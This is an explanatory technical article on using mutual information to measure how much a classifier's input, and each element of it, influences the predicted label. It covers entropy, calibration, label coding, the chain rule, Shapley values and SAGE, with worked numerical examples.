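# Mutual information as a measure of how much each input influences a classifier's output

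## What it means for an input to carry information about a prediction

Mutual information, a measure from information theory, is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, it measures how strongly the output depends on the input. The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). With more work, the same calculation gives a number for each element of the input, which can be any part someone wants to score, such as a word, a passage, an image patch or a table column.

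### Classifiers and attribution

Most modern classifiers produce a probability for every label. Given a film review, a sentiment classifier might return 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". These probabilities, written p(y|x) for label y and input x, form the output distribution. A neural network usually gets them by computing a raw score for each label and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the results are positive and sum to 1.

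Information theory works with random variables, so we need one to represent the classifier's output distribution. We usually imagine drawing a label at random from that distribution and call it the predicted label, Y. For the review above, Y is "positive" with probability 0.9. Most working classifiers report the most probable label instead, but they choose it after computing the probabilities, and Bridle, Heading and MacKay don't include that step in their definition of a classifier in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*.

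Y is the label the classifier predicts, not the true label in the data. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the mutual information between an image and its true class, which bounds the accuracy that the best possible classifier could reach. Mutual information with the predicted label has no such link to accuracy. For example, swapping the two labels in every output of a good sentiment classifier would make it very inaccurate without changing the mutual information between input and prediction.

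An attribution method gives each input element a score for its part in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a standard formal definition, in which an attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure each feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input, such as a black image for an image classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, because a score has meaning only relative to a stated reference. The reference for mutual information is a distribution of inputs, and much of what follows depends on it.

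*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the two dominant families of methods. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the output changes with a tiny change in each input value. They need only one or a few passes through the network, but they require access to its internals. Perturbation-based methods change or remove an element and record how much the output changes. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, but the number of model runs grows with the number of elements. As with perturbation methods, the only access needed to calculate mutual information is the ability to send the model inputs and read back probabilities.

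Both families mostly produce local explanations, which concern a single prediction, such as why a model classified one review as positive. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) explains why local methods are so common. A simple model with meaningful features can have one score per feature for all inputs, but we can't assume that a particular pixel always contributes in a similar way, because it may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

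Mutual information is an average over inputs, so it is a global measure. It suits elements that have the same role in every input, such as the "income" column of a loan table or the passage in a reading test. It can also be computed for the top left pixel of an image, but the result is rarely interesting because that pixel's role changes from image to image.

### Entropy and the quantities built from it

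Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. For the predicted label it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where the sum runs over the labels. Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of labels, when all are equally likely. With two labels the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Here p(y) means the probability of label y before anyone has looked at the input, which is the classifier's prediction averaged over all inputs: p(y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x).

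Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, after someone sees the input:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X=x).

Each H(Y|X=x) is the entropy of one output distribution. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average of these entropies over all predictions.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)].

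The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty from before seeing the input to after:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Equivalently, mutual information is the average over inputs of the KL divergence, which measures how far each input's prediction p(y|x) is from the average prediction p(y). This form shows that mutual information is never negative and is zero only when every input gets the same prediction.

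Conditional mutual information applies the same subtraction when part of the input is already in hand. For two elements X₁ and X₂,

I(Y;X₁|X₂) = H(Y|X₂) − H(Y|X₁,X₂).

The conditional mutual information between X₁ and the prediction, given X₂, is how much X₁ further reduces uncertainty about the prediction once X₂ is known. If a weather table lists the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, either column may carry a good deal of information about the prediction, but the conditional mutual information of the Fahrenheit column given the Celsius column is zero.

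### An example with two inputs

Take a classifier with two labels and a world with only two inputs, A and B, which are equally likely.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Prediction for B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| Average of the two predictions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.688 |

If we don't know the input, label 1 has probability 0.55, close to a coin toss, and the label's entropy is 0.688 nats. Knowing the input reduces the entropy to 0.325 nats half the time and 0.500 nats the other half, an average of 0.413 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.688 − 0.413 = 0.275 nats, or about 0.4 bits.

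The KL form gives the same answer. The prediction for A lies 0.293 nats from the average and the prediction for B lies 0.258 nats from it, and the mean of those is 0.275. (Measured the other way round, from the average to A's prediction, the divergence is 0.406, which is the asymmetry mentioned above.)

Mutual information depends on how much the predictions differ between inputs, so neither certainty nor doubt is enough to produce it. If both inputs got (0.55, 0.45), the averaged prediction would still have an entropy of 0.688, but the mutual information would be zero because the uncertainty would be just as large after seeing the input. It would also be zero if the classifier were nearly certain and gave both inputs (0.99, 0.01). If the classifier instead reported only its top label, always label 1 for A and always label 2 for B, the mutual information would rise to the full 0.693 nats.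 Rounding the probabilities to a single choice would therefore make the dependence on the input look two and a half times as large.

### Influence relative to a distribution of inputs

The figure of 0.275 nats depends on A and B being equally common. With the same classifier, the mutual information falls to 0.113 nats if A occurs 90% of the time, to 0.013 nats if A occurs 99% of the time, and to zero if A is the only input that occurs.

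The mutual information between two variables can never exceed the entropy of either, as Scarlett (2025) proves in the lecture notes *CS5275 Lecture 8*. An input that never varies has zero entropy, so it carries no information about anything. Shannon built the theory on the same premise, that a message matters as "one selected from a set of possible messages".

A part of the input that never changes has zero mutual information with the predicted label, even if the model depends on it. Suppose every input to a language-model classifier begins with the same instruction, "Decide whether this review is positive or negative". Deleting the instruction might ruin the predictions, but since it is the same every time, it cannot account for any difference between them. Zero is the right answer for someone asking why predictions differ across a dataset, but it would badly mislead someone asking what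 the model needs in order to work, for whom a deletion test would be more useful.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened to alter a feature. Most attribution methods measure association relative to some reference distribution, and so does the mutual information between a single element and the prediction. A word that the network ignores can therefore still carry information about the prediction if it tends to appear alongside a word that the network uses.

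The lopsided version of the example also shows how much an average can differ from an individual case. When A makes up 99% of inputs, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.340 nats and the prediction for B has an entropy of 0.500 nats, so someone who learns that the input is B becomes less certain about the label. The global score of 0.013 does not show this increase. Scarlett points out that extra knowledge can increase uncertainty for particular values, even though it never does so on average.

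### Where the formula came from

Machine learning researchers have long used the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, for quite different purposes. In the early 1990s, Bridle and colleagues applied it to a classifier's inputs, much as in the example above, but as a training target. They wanted a network to sort unlabelled data into classes, and reasoned that a good sorting should be decisive about each input (low average entropy) and spread the inputs evenly over the classes (high entropy of the average). Mutual information increases with both. They also warned that maximizing it does not guarantee sensible classes, because any rule that divides the data into equal groups and assigns each input with full certainty reaches the maximum, however arbitrary the groups. The same warning applies when mutual information is used to measure influence, since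 a high value shows that predictions vary sharply with the input but not whether they vary for good reasons.

Later work applied the same formula to variation in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Bayesian deep learning uses a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed set, and each plausible setting of the weights gives its own prediction for the same input. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used the entropy difference to choose which example a person should label next. They looked for inputs where each setting gives a confident prediction but the average is uncertain because the predictions differ.

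Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be computed from the entropy of the model's parameters or from the entropy of the labels. The formula uses the labels because entropy is easy to compute over a few labels, while the entropy of the parameters is hard to estimate and, for some models, not even well defined. This also helps when the input is text, because the formula doesn't require the entropy of all possible film reviews, which nobody can write down.

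In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues interpret the terms as kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, which comes from noise in the world that more data will not remove. The mutual information between the prediction and the weights is the difference between the two, and it is the epistemic part, which more data can reduce. In one of their tests, on a simulated system with complicated noise, choosing new data by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood of 1.18 (higher is better), against 0.57 for choosing by total entropy. On a simpler problem, where the total and epistemic uncertainty behaved alike, the two methods gave almost the same result.

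Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, state the same decomposition for classifiers and credit Depeweg and colleagues with the interpretation. They also tested whether an uncertainty score could separate familiar handwritten digits from unfamiliar characters in noisy images. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, total entropy scored 58.4 and mutual information 79.1, both computed from repeated runs of one network with random units switched off. Subtracting the average entropy improved the score, but Malinin and Gales still counted both results as failures. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the decomposition standard for choosing training examples and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

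In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks*, Wang, Gales and Raina (2024) apply the formula to the input again, holding the model fixed and letting the text vary. They cite the two uncertainty papers to support using mutual information as a measure of influence. Those papers support the algebra, but they are weaker support for the interpretation because they hold the input fixed and vary the weights. The work of Bridle and colleagues is a closer precedent.

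The change also affects what a large value means. A large value over weights is a warning that equally plausible versions of the model disagree about one input, whereas a large value over inputs is normal, since a classifier that gave every review the same prediction would be useless. Wang and colleagues' new step was to apply the measure to the separate elements of a text input, such as the passage and the question in a reading test, and to compare each element's share with the total.

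## Measuring the total influence of the input

Wang and colleagues express the influence of each element as a share of the total, I(Y;X), which must be computed first. This involves choosing a set of inputs, running the classifier on each one, saving the probabilities, and averaging them label by label. The total is the entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The arithmetic is easier than making the handful of choices that can move the result from near zero to near its maximum for the same classifier.

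### Running the measurement

The chosen inputs represent the whole distribution of inputs, so the total describes the classifier's behaviour on those inputs and others like them. Wang and colleagues used 500 reviews from each of their main sentiment datasets, partly to limit the cost of having GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, paraphrase every text at several reading levels. They computed the total over the paraphrases. Their classifiers are slightly less accurate on the paraphrases than on the original text. On RACE++, a collection of English exam questions from China, accuracy falls from 86.0% to 82.9%.

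The total also depends on how the inputs are weighted. In the reading tests, Wang and colleagues average first over the questions and paraphrases for each passage, then over passages, so every passage counts equally. If one passage has two questions and another has eight, each of the two questions has four times the weight of each of the eight. Weighting passages equally is reasonable, but giving every question equal weight would use a different distribution and produce a somewhat different total.

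Running a model built as a classifier is simple, but a language model needs an extra step because its probabilities cover its entire vocabulary. For the reading tests, Wang and colleagues take the raw scores for the letters A, B, C and D from Llama-2, an open language model, and apply softmax to those four alone. This discards the probability the model gave to other words, which may be a lot. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, note that chat models often open with words like "Certainly" or "Sure". In their tests, they start the reply with "Answer:" so that a letter is the natural next word.

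According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, commercial models that run on the provider's servers rarely expose the probabilities of the answer options. Without access, these probabilities have to be estimated by asking each question many times and counting the answers, which costs more and adds sampling error.

A program can compute the mutual information in one pass through the data by keeping a running sum of the probabilities and another of the entropies. Bridle and colleagues needed two passes because they were training the network on this quantity, and each adjustment depended on the average over all the data.

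### Which label Y stands for

Wang and colleagues take Y to be a label drawn from the classifier's probabilities. With this choice, a prediction of 0.51 for "positive" differs from a prediction of 0.99, and the mutual information reflects shifts in probability even if the most probable label stays the same.

Y could instead be the single top label. The input then determines Y, so the conditional entropy is zero and the total equals the entropy of the top labels. This is why rounding raised the total to 0.693 nats in the example with inputs A and B. Rounding can also lower the total. A classifier whose probability for "positive" ranges from 0.51 to 0.99 has a total of zero, because its top label never changes. The total now measures only how evenly the classifier uses its labels, which you could learn by counting them. The top label is still a sensible choice for a system whose users see only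 that label, but the total is then the least interesting part of the analysis.

Y could also be the true label, in which case the total measures the data as well as the model. *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* (2021) makes the connection through the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If all M labels are equally common, then

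I(true label;X) = ln M − lowest achievable loss.

A real classifier rarely reaches the lowest achievable loss, so its loss gives a lower bound on the information the inputs carry about the true labels. For example, a loss of 0.20 nats on a balanced two-label task means that the inputs carry at least 0.693 − 0.20 = 0.493 nats. This information is a property of the reviews and their labels, and the classifier is used only to measure it.

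A classifier's output can carry a lot of information about the input but none about the true label. For example, a classifier might give "positive" a probability of 0.99 if a review has an even number of words and 0.01 if it has an odd number. If the two cases are equally common, the predicted label carries 0.637 nats about the input, close to the maximum. If word counts are unrelated to sentiment, it carries no information about the true label.

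The input's total influence on the predicted label equals the information between the true label and the classifier's output when the classifier's confidence is accurate. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021) proves that, for a balanced two-label task with accurate confidences, the information between the true label and the output is one bit minus the average entropy of the predictions. The input's total influence has the same formula, provided the average prediction splits evenly between the labels. The two quantities differ for the word-counting classifier because it is 99% confident but right half the time.

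### Calibration and temperature

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and it tends to become too confident on new examples.

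The proposed remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. On one 110-layer image classifier, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

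Input A from the earlier example has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which raw scores of 2.197 and 0 would produce. At T = 2, the scores become 1.099 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.325 to 0.562 nats. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that we can get the same probabilities without the raw scores by raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

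Applying the same temperature to input B, and keeping A and B equally common, gives these totals:

| Temperature | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Total influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988, 0.012 | 0.059, 0.941 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.200, 0.800 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.090 |

Each input's most probable label is the same in every row, but the total varies sixfold. If T = 2 gives the calibrated probabilities, the original total of 0.275 is about three times the calibrated total.

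Overconfidence usually inflates the total in this way, but not always. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy of any prediction that isn't already uniform, so sharpening always shrinks the term that the formula subtracts. They also point out that the averaged prediction need not spread out as the temperature rises. Sharpening can shrink both terms and lower the total. Suppose two equally common inputs give label 1 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85. Halving the temperature changes these to 0.997 and 0.970, and the total drops from 0.014 to 0.007 nats because the two predictions are now more alike. This happens when nearly all predictions favour the same label. If the predictions are spread across the labels, overconfidence generally makes the total too high.

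Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held out from training. Wang and colleagues cite them for the method but instead set T so that the average top probability equals the accuracy. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, find little practical difference between the two rules. For one image classifier the rules gave temperatures of 1.78 and 1.86, and for another 2.14 and 2.28. No single temperature, even one that matches the averages, can guarantee that the probabilities are right at every level of confidence.

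Under both rules, if the classifier happens to make no mistakes on a small held-out set, the best temperature is zero and every prediction becomes certain. The total then rises to the entropy of the top labels. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which prevents calibration from making a model more confident than it was.

For language models, the correction can be large. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, the average gap between stated and actual frequencies rose from 0.06 to 0.42, while accuracy rose only from 49% to 58%. Comparing the uncalibrated totals of the raw and chat versions would mostly compare their confidence. The correction takes little compute because it needs only saved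 scores. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled stored yes/no scores at several temperatures without running the language models again. This improved one overconfident model's calibration but could not fix answers where the wrong label had the higher score.

Wang and colleagues consider calibration necessary for the absolute values to be meaningful. That seems right if the aim is, like theirs, to compare models or to use a model as a stand-in for human test takers. It is less clear if the aim is to describe a deployed system. If a program acts on the raw probabilities or samples its answers from them, a calibrated total describes a system with less extreme probabilities than the one in use. In that case I would report both totals, along with the temperature.

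### How the labels are coded

In sentiment classification, "positive" means the same thing for every review, but in a multiple-choice test, option C is a different statement in every question. Averaging predictions across questions therefore requires deciding which option in one question to match with which option in another.

Wang and colleagues reorder the options so that the correct one always comes first. Y then records whether the model chooses the right answer or one of the three wrong ones, regardless of the letter originally printed beside it. The total measures how much the model's confidence in the right answer, and its division of the remaining probability among the wrong ones, vary from question to question. A perfect and fully confident model would score zero, because every prediction would be the same. Without the reordering, if the correct answers were spread evenly over the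 letters, the same model would score ln 4 (1.386 nats), the maximum for four labels.

An approximate check shows how much this matters for the published RACE++ total of 0.298. It assumes that calibration makes the average top probability equal to the 82.9% accuracy on paraphrased passages. A prediction with a given top probability has the highest entropy when the other three options share the remainder equally. For a top probability of 0.829, that maximum is about 0.65 nats. Letting the top probability vary around the same average can't raise the average entropy, so the average entropy of the predictions is also at most about 0.65 nats.

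If the letters were balanced and the classifier had no preference for any of them, the averaged prediction would be 0.25 for each letter, with an entropy of 1.386 nats. The total would then be at least 1.386 − 0.645, or about 0.74, far above the reported 0.298. Imperfect calibration is unlikely to explain the gap, since with balanced letters the average top probability would have to fall to about 0.62 for the total to be that low.

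When the correct option comes first, a total of 0.298 is unsurprising. In a calibrated model with these figures, the average probability of the right option is between about 0.70 and 0.83. It falls below the average top probability when the model's top option is sometimes wrong and the right option gets only a small probability. The entropy of the averaged prediction is then at most 0.95 nats at the low end of that range and 0.65 at the high end, which is high enough to allow the reported total. In the simplest case, every prediction gives 0.829 to the top option and 0.057 to each other option, and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The total is then 0.301, very close to the published figure.

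This coding suits a study of question difficulty, where a question counts as easy if the model gives the right answer a high probability. The measurement then needs an answer key, even though Y is still a label drawn from the model's own probabilities. The 0.298 is also not comparable with a total from a multiple-choice study that left the letters shuffled.

Reordering the options can also change the predictions if the model sees them in their new order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) cites evidence that reordering can alter a language model's choices enough to change benchmark rankings. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the correct answer at the same letter every time to test whether accuracy depends on the answer's position. A model biased toward A would appear more accurate, and more consistently confident, on data where A is always right.

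Wang and colleagues' description does not make clear whether they showed the model the options in the new order or relabelled its outputs afterwards. Their RoBERTa model scores each option separately, so order cannot affect it. It reaches 84.2% on the original RACE++ passages, against 86.0% for Llama-2. The small gap is weak evidence that position did not help Llama-2 much.

It is safer to run the model on several orders of the options, match each probability back to its option, average the probabilities for each option, and only then put the correct option first. Averaging reduces the effect of option order but doesn't remove it. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, combining answers across orders cut the number of questions whose answer changed with the order by about a third.

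But the total is a poor way to detect a preference for certain letters, which plain counts show much more clearly. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific papers, a system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions. The entropy of those choices is 1.290 nats, only 7% below the maximum, although the system chose D nearly twice as often as it would have in an even split.

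### Bounds as a check on a reported figure

Any reported total should lie between zero and the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is at most the logarithm of the number of labels. A negative total means the calculation is wrong, often because the two terms used different inputs or weights.

Bridle and colleagues plotted their results as a fraction of the logarithm of the number of labels, which makes it easier to compare tasks with different numbers of labels. The entropy of the averaged prediction is a tighter upper limit when the labels are unevenly distributed. The RACE++ total is 21% of ln 4, but at least 31% of the entropy of its averaged prediction under the assumptions above.

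The upper bound sometimes shows whether a total is in bits or nats. A total of 0.85 on a two-label task must be in bits, because the maximum in nats is 0.693. For IMDb, a set of film reviews, Wang and colleagues report a total of 0.472 without a unit. This is below both 0.693 nats and 1 bit, so the upper bound alone doesn't show which unit they used.

The classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound that shows whether the total of 0.472 is in bits or nats. The classifier gets 93.4% of the paraphrased IMDb reviews right, so calibration should make its average top probability 0.934. A two-label prediction with that top probability has an entropy of 0.243 nats, and the average entropy can't be higher. If positive and negative predictions balance, the total must be at least 0.693 − 0.243 = 0.450 nats, or 0.649 bits. A total of 0.472 is therefore too low in bits but falls between the lower and upper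 bounds in nats. Another table in the same study puts the accuracy at 94.0%, which raises the lower bound to 0.466 nats but doesn't change the conclusion. The reading-test totals come from the same formula, so they are presumably in nats too.

The IMDb total is also very close to its lower bound. A calibrated classifier reaches that bound when it is equally confident in every prediction, so this one is probably about equally confident on most reviews, and its total adds little information beyond its accuracy. A second model in the study, based on BERT, is slightly less accurate on the same paraphrased reviews, at 92.9%, but has a higher total of 0.483 nats. Its lower bound is 0.437 nats, and the larger gap suggests that its confidence varies more between reviews.

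## Dividing the total among the elements

The separate influences of the elements usually don't add up to the total influence, because how much information one element adds depends on which others are already known. Dividing the total therefore requires a rule for information that several elements share and another for information that only their combination provides.

### Why the element influences don't add up

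Suppose a classifier has two labels, 0 and 1, and its input has two elements, X₁ and X₂. Each element is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the four possible inputs are equally likely.

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability of label 1 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |

The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the average entropy of the four predictions is 0.468. The total influence is the difference, 0.225 nats.

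We measure the influence of X₁ alone by first averaging the predictions over X₂. If X₁ is 0, the probability of label 1 is 0.2, the mean of 0.1 and 0.3. If X₁ is 1, the probability is 0.8. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.500, so I(Y;X₁) = 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. Knowing only X₂ gives probabilities of 0.4 or 0.6, with an entropy of 0.673, so I(Y;X₂) = 0.020. The two influences add up to 0.213, which is 0.012 less than the total.

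The conditional influences, by contrast, sum to more than the total. X₁ adds 0.225 − 0.020 = 0.205 nats when X₂ is known, and X₂ adds 0.225 − 0.193 = 0.032 nats when X₁ is known. They sum to 0.237 nats, which is 0.012 more than the total.

The gap has an exact formula:

I(Y;X₁,X₂) − I(Y;X₁) − I(Y;X₂) = I(X₁;X₂|Y) − I(X₁;X₂).

The right-hand side is the dependence between the elements given the label, minus their dependence without it. When the elements are independent, the last term is zero, so their influences can add up to less than the total but not more. In the running model, the elements become dependent once we know the label. Among inputs with label 1, X₂ is 1 in 75% of the cases where X₁ is 0, but in only 56% of the cases where X₁ is 1.

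The missing 0.012 nats come from the shape of the entropy curve, which is flat near 0.5 and steep near 0 and 1. When X₁ is unknown, X₂ moves the prediction between 0.4 and 0.6, where entropy hardly changes. When X₁ is known to be 0, X₂ moves the prediction between 0.1 and 0.3, where the same step of 0.2 changes entropy more. The gap doesn't mean that the classifier looks for particular combinations of the elements. Changing X₁ from 0 to 1 always adds 0.6 to the probability of label 1, and changing X₂ always adds 0.2. The effects are also additive in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, so a logistic regression without an interaction term could produce this table.

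Two extreme classifiers, both certain of every label, show how large the gap can be. In the exclusive-or case, the elements are again independent, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the duplicate case, X₂ is a copy of X₁, and the label is their shared value.

| | Total | Each element alone | Each element given the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running model | 0.225 | 0.193 and 0.020 | 0.205 and 0.032 |
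| Exclusive-or | 0.693 | 0 and 0 | 0.693 and 0.693 |
| Duplicates | 0.693 | 0.693 and 0.693 | 0 and 0 |

Both classifiers use their input, but the element influences are all zero for the exclusive-or classifier and the conditional influences are all zero for the duplicate classifier. Computing only one kind of influence can therefore lead to the false conclusion that a classifier ignores its input.

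### Adding the elements in order

One way to make the parts add up is to reveal the elements one at a time and credit each with the drop in entropy it brings. For two elements, adding and subtracting H(Y|X₁) in the definition of the total gives

H(Y) − H(Y|X₁,X₂) = [H(Y) − H(Y|X₁)] + [H(Y|X₁) − H(Y|X₁,X₂)].

The brackets are I(Y;X₁) and I(Y;X₂|X₁). The same step works for any number of elements and gives the chain rule:

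I(Y;X₁,…,X_d) = I(Y;X₁) + I(Y;X₂|X₁) + … + I(Y;X_d|X₁,…,X_{d−1}).

The terms are never negative and always add up to the total, but their sizes depend on the order in which the elements are revealed. In the running model, revealing X₁ first gives 0.193 to X₁ and 0.032 to X₂, so X₂'s share is 14%. Revealing X₂ first gives 0.020 to X₂ and 0.205 to X₁, which lowers X₂'s share to 9%. The first element revealed gets the whole total when the elements are duplicates, and the last one gets it when the output is their exclusive-or.

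This is fine if the elements have a natural order, such as a passage followed by a question about it, but much less satisfactory for the columns of a loan table, whose order in the file is arbitrary.

Text has an obvious order, and *IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model writes as reasoning before its final answer. To estimate a token's term, the method cuts the reasoning off just before and just after that token, makes the model answer immediately each time, and compares the entropies of the two answer distributions. Training then rewards tokens with large terms, so that the model learns to reason more briefly. The paper justifies this choice by claiming that, for any k, keeping the k tokens with the largest terms preserves the most information about the answer.

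The claim holds in the running model, where X₁ has the larger term in both orders and is the better element to keep, but it does not hold in general. Let A and B be independent fair coin tosses, let the answer be their exclusive-or, and let C be a hint that matches the answer 80% of the time, with errors independent of A and B. If the tokens come in the order C, A, B, their terms are 0.193, 0 and 0.500 nats.

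| Tokens to keep | Choice by largest terms | Information kept | Best choice | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | C | 0.193 |
| 2 | B and C | 0.193 | A and B | 0.693 |

B has the largest term only because A came before it, and without A it gives no information about the output. Choosing tokens one at a time by how much each adds to those already chosen doesn't solve the problem either, because C is chosen first and then neither A nor B adds anything by itself. The reliable method is to compare whole sets of tokens, but this soon requires a lot of computation.

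The training results don't depend on the claim, because the method never deletes tokens from finished reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the method cut the average length of one 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 157 tokens to 84, while the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts fell by about half a percentage point. Removing the information term from the reward made a smaller model less efficient per token. These results are decent evidence that the terms are a useful training signal, but not that they identify which tokens to keep.

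### Averaging over every order

If the elements have no natural order, we can average each element's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's gains among its members. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) describes each order as a different path from knowing nothing to knowing everything, and an element's score as its average contribution along those paths.

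The running model has only two orders. X₁ contributes 0.193 nats in one and 0.205 in the other, so its score is 0.199. The score of X₂ is the average of 0.020 and 0.032, or 0.026. The scores add up to 0.225, as they must, since the contributions add up to the total in every order. For d elements the formula is

φⱼ = (1/d) Σ I(Y;Xⱼ|X_S) / C(d−1,|S|).

The sum runs over every set S of the other elements, including the empty set, and C(d−1,|S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. Each size of set therefore has the same total weight. Computing the sum exactly requires the mutual information for 1,024 subsets with ten elements and for more than a billion with thirty, so in practice programs sample random orders of the elements.

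*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists five properties that together single out this formula. The scores add up to the total, elements that always contribute equally get equal scores, and an element that never contributes gets zero. An element's score never falls when its contributions grow, and the scores for a weighted sum of problems are the same weighted sum of the scores for the individual problems.

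The drawback is that different situations can produce the same Shapley score. Each element scores 0.347 nats in both the exclusive-or and the duplicate case, yet removing one duplicate loses no information, while removing one input of the exclusive-or loses all of it. Shapley scores therefore cannot show which columns of a table are safe to drop.

The scores also depend on how we divide the input. If we add an exact copy of X₁ to our example model without changing any prediction, the two copies score 0.098 each, about half of the original 0.199, and X₂ rises slightly to 0.028. With seven copies, each one scores below X₂, although X₁ alone still carries nearly ten times as much information as X₂ alone. This matters for text, which contains a lot of repetition.

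### Predicted labels, true labels and SAGE

Covert and colleagues' method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among its input elements. The value of a set S of elements is the loss of a constant prediction minus the loss of the model when it has only the elements in S. To run the model without the other elements, they average its predictions over the values those elements could take, given the values of the ones in S.

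They then prove that these values are mutual information if the loss is cross-entropy and the classifier is optimal, meaning that for every input x it outputs the true probability p(y|x) of each label y.

1. Averaging p(y|x) over the missing elements gives p(y|x_S), which is the best possible prediction from the elements in S.
2. The cross-entropy loss of that prediction is the conditional entropy of the true label given X_S.
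3. With no elements at all, the loss is the entropy of the true label.
4. The difference is I(true label;X_S), so adding element j to S contributes I(true label;Xⱼ|X_S).

Putting these contributions into the Shapley formula gives the SAGE scores.

The proof requires an optimal classifier, and no real classifier is optimal for the true label. But every classifier is optimal at predicting a label Y drawn from its own probabilities. If we replace the true label with this predicted label, the proof applies exactly, however bad the classifier is, and the scores are the Shapley values of I(Y;X_S). SAGE on the predicted label is therefore the same calculation as the division in the previous subsection.

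With true labels and an imperfect model, the loss for a subset is the conditional entropy of the true label plus the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. A SAGE score therefore reflects both an element's information and the errors it causes, and it can be negative. Suppose the true labels in the running model are coin tosses unrelated to the input. The classifier still makes confident predictions, so its loss is 0.992 nats, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 0.5. The scores are −0.251 for X₁ and −0.048 for X₂. The scores for the predicted label are still 0.199 and 0.026. Negative scores are useful for finding faults. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month column of a bank's marketing data by one, its SAGE score dropped sharply.

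The SAGE paper also tested whether scores add up sensibly by retraining models on thousands of random subsets of the inputs and correlating each model's performance with the sum of its inputs' scores. It compared SAGE with training a model on each input alone, which corresponds to element influence, and with removing one input at a time, which corresponds to conditional influence.

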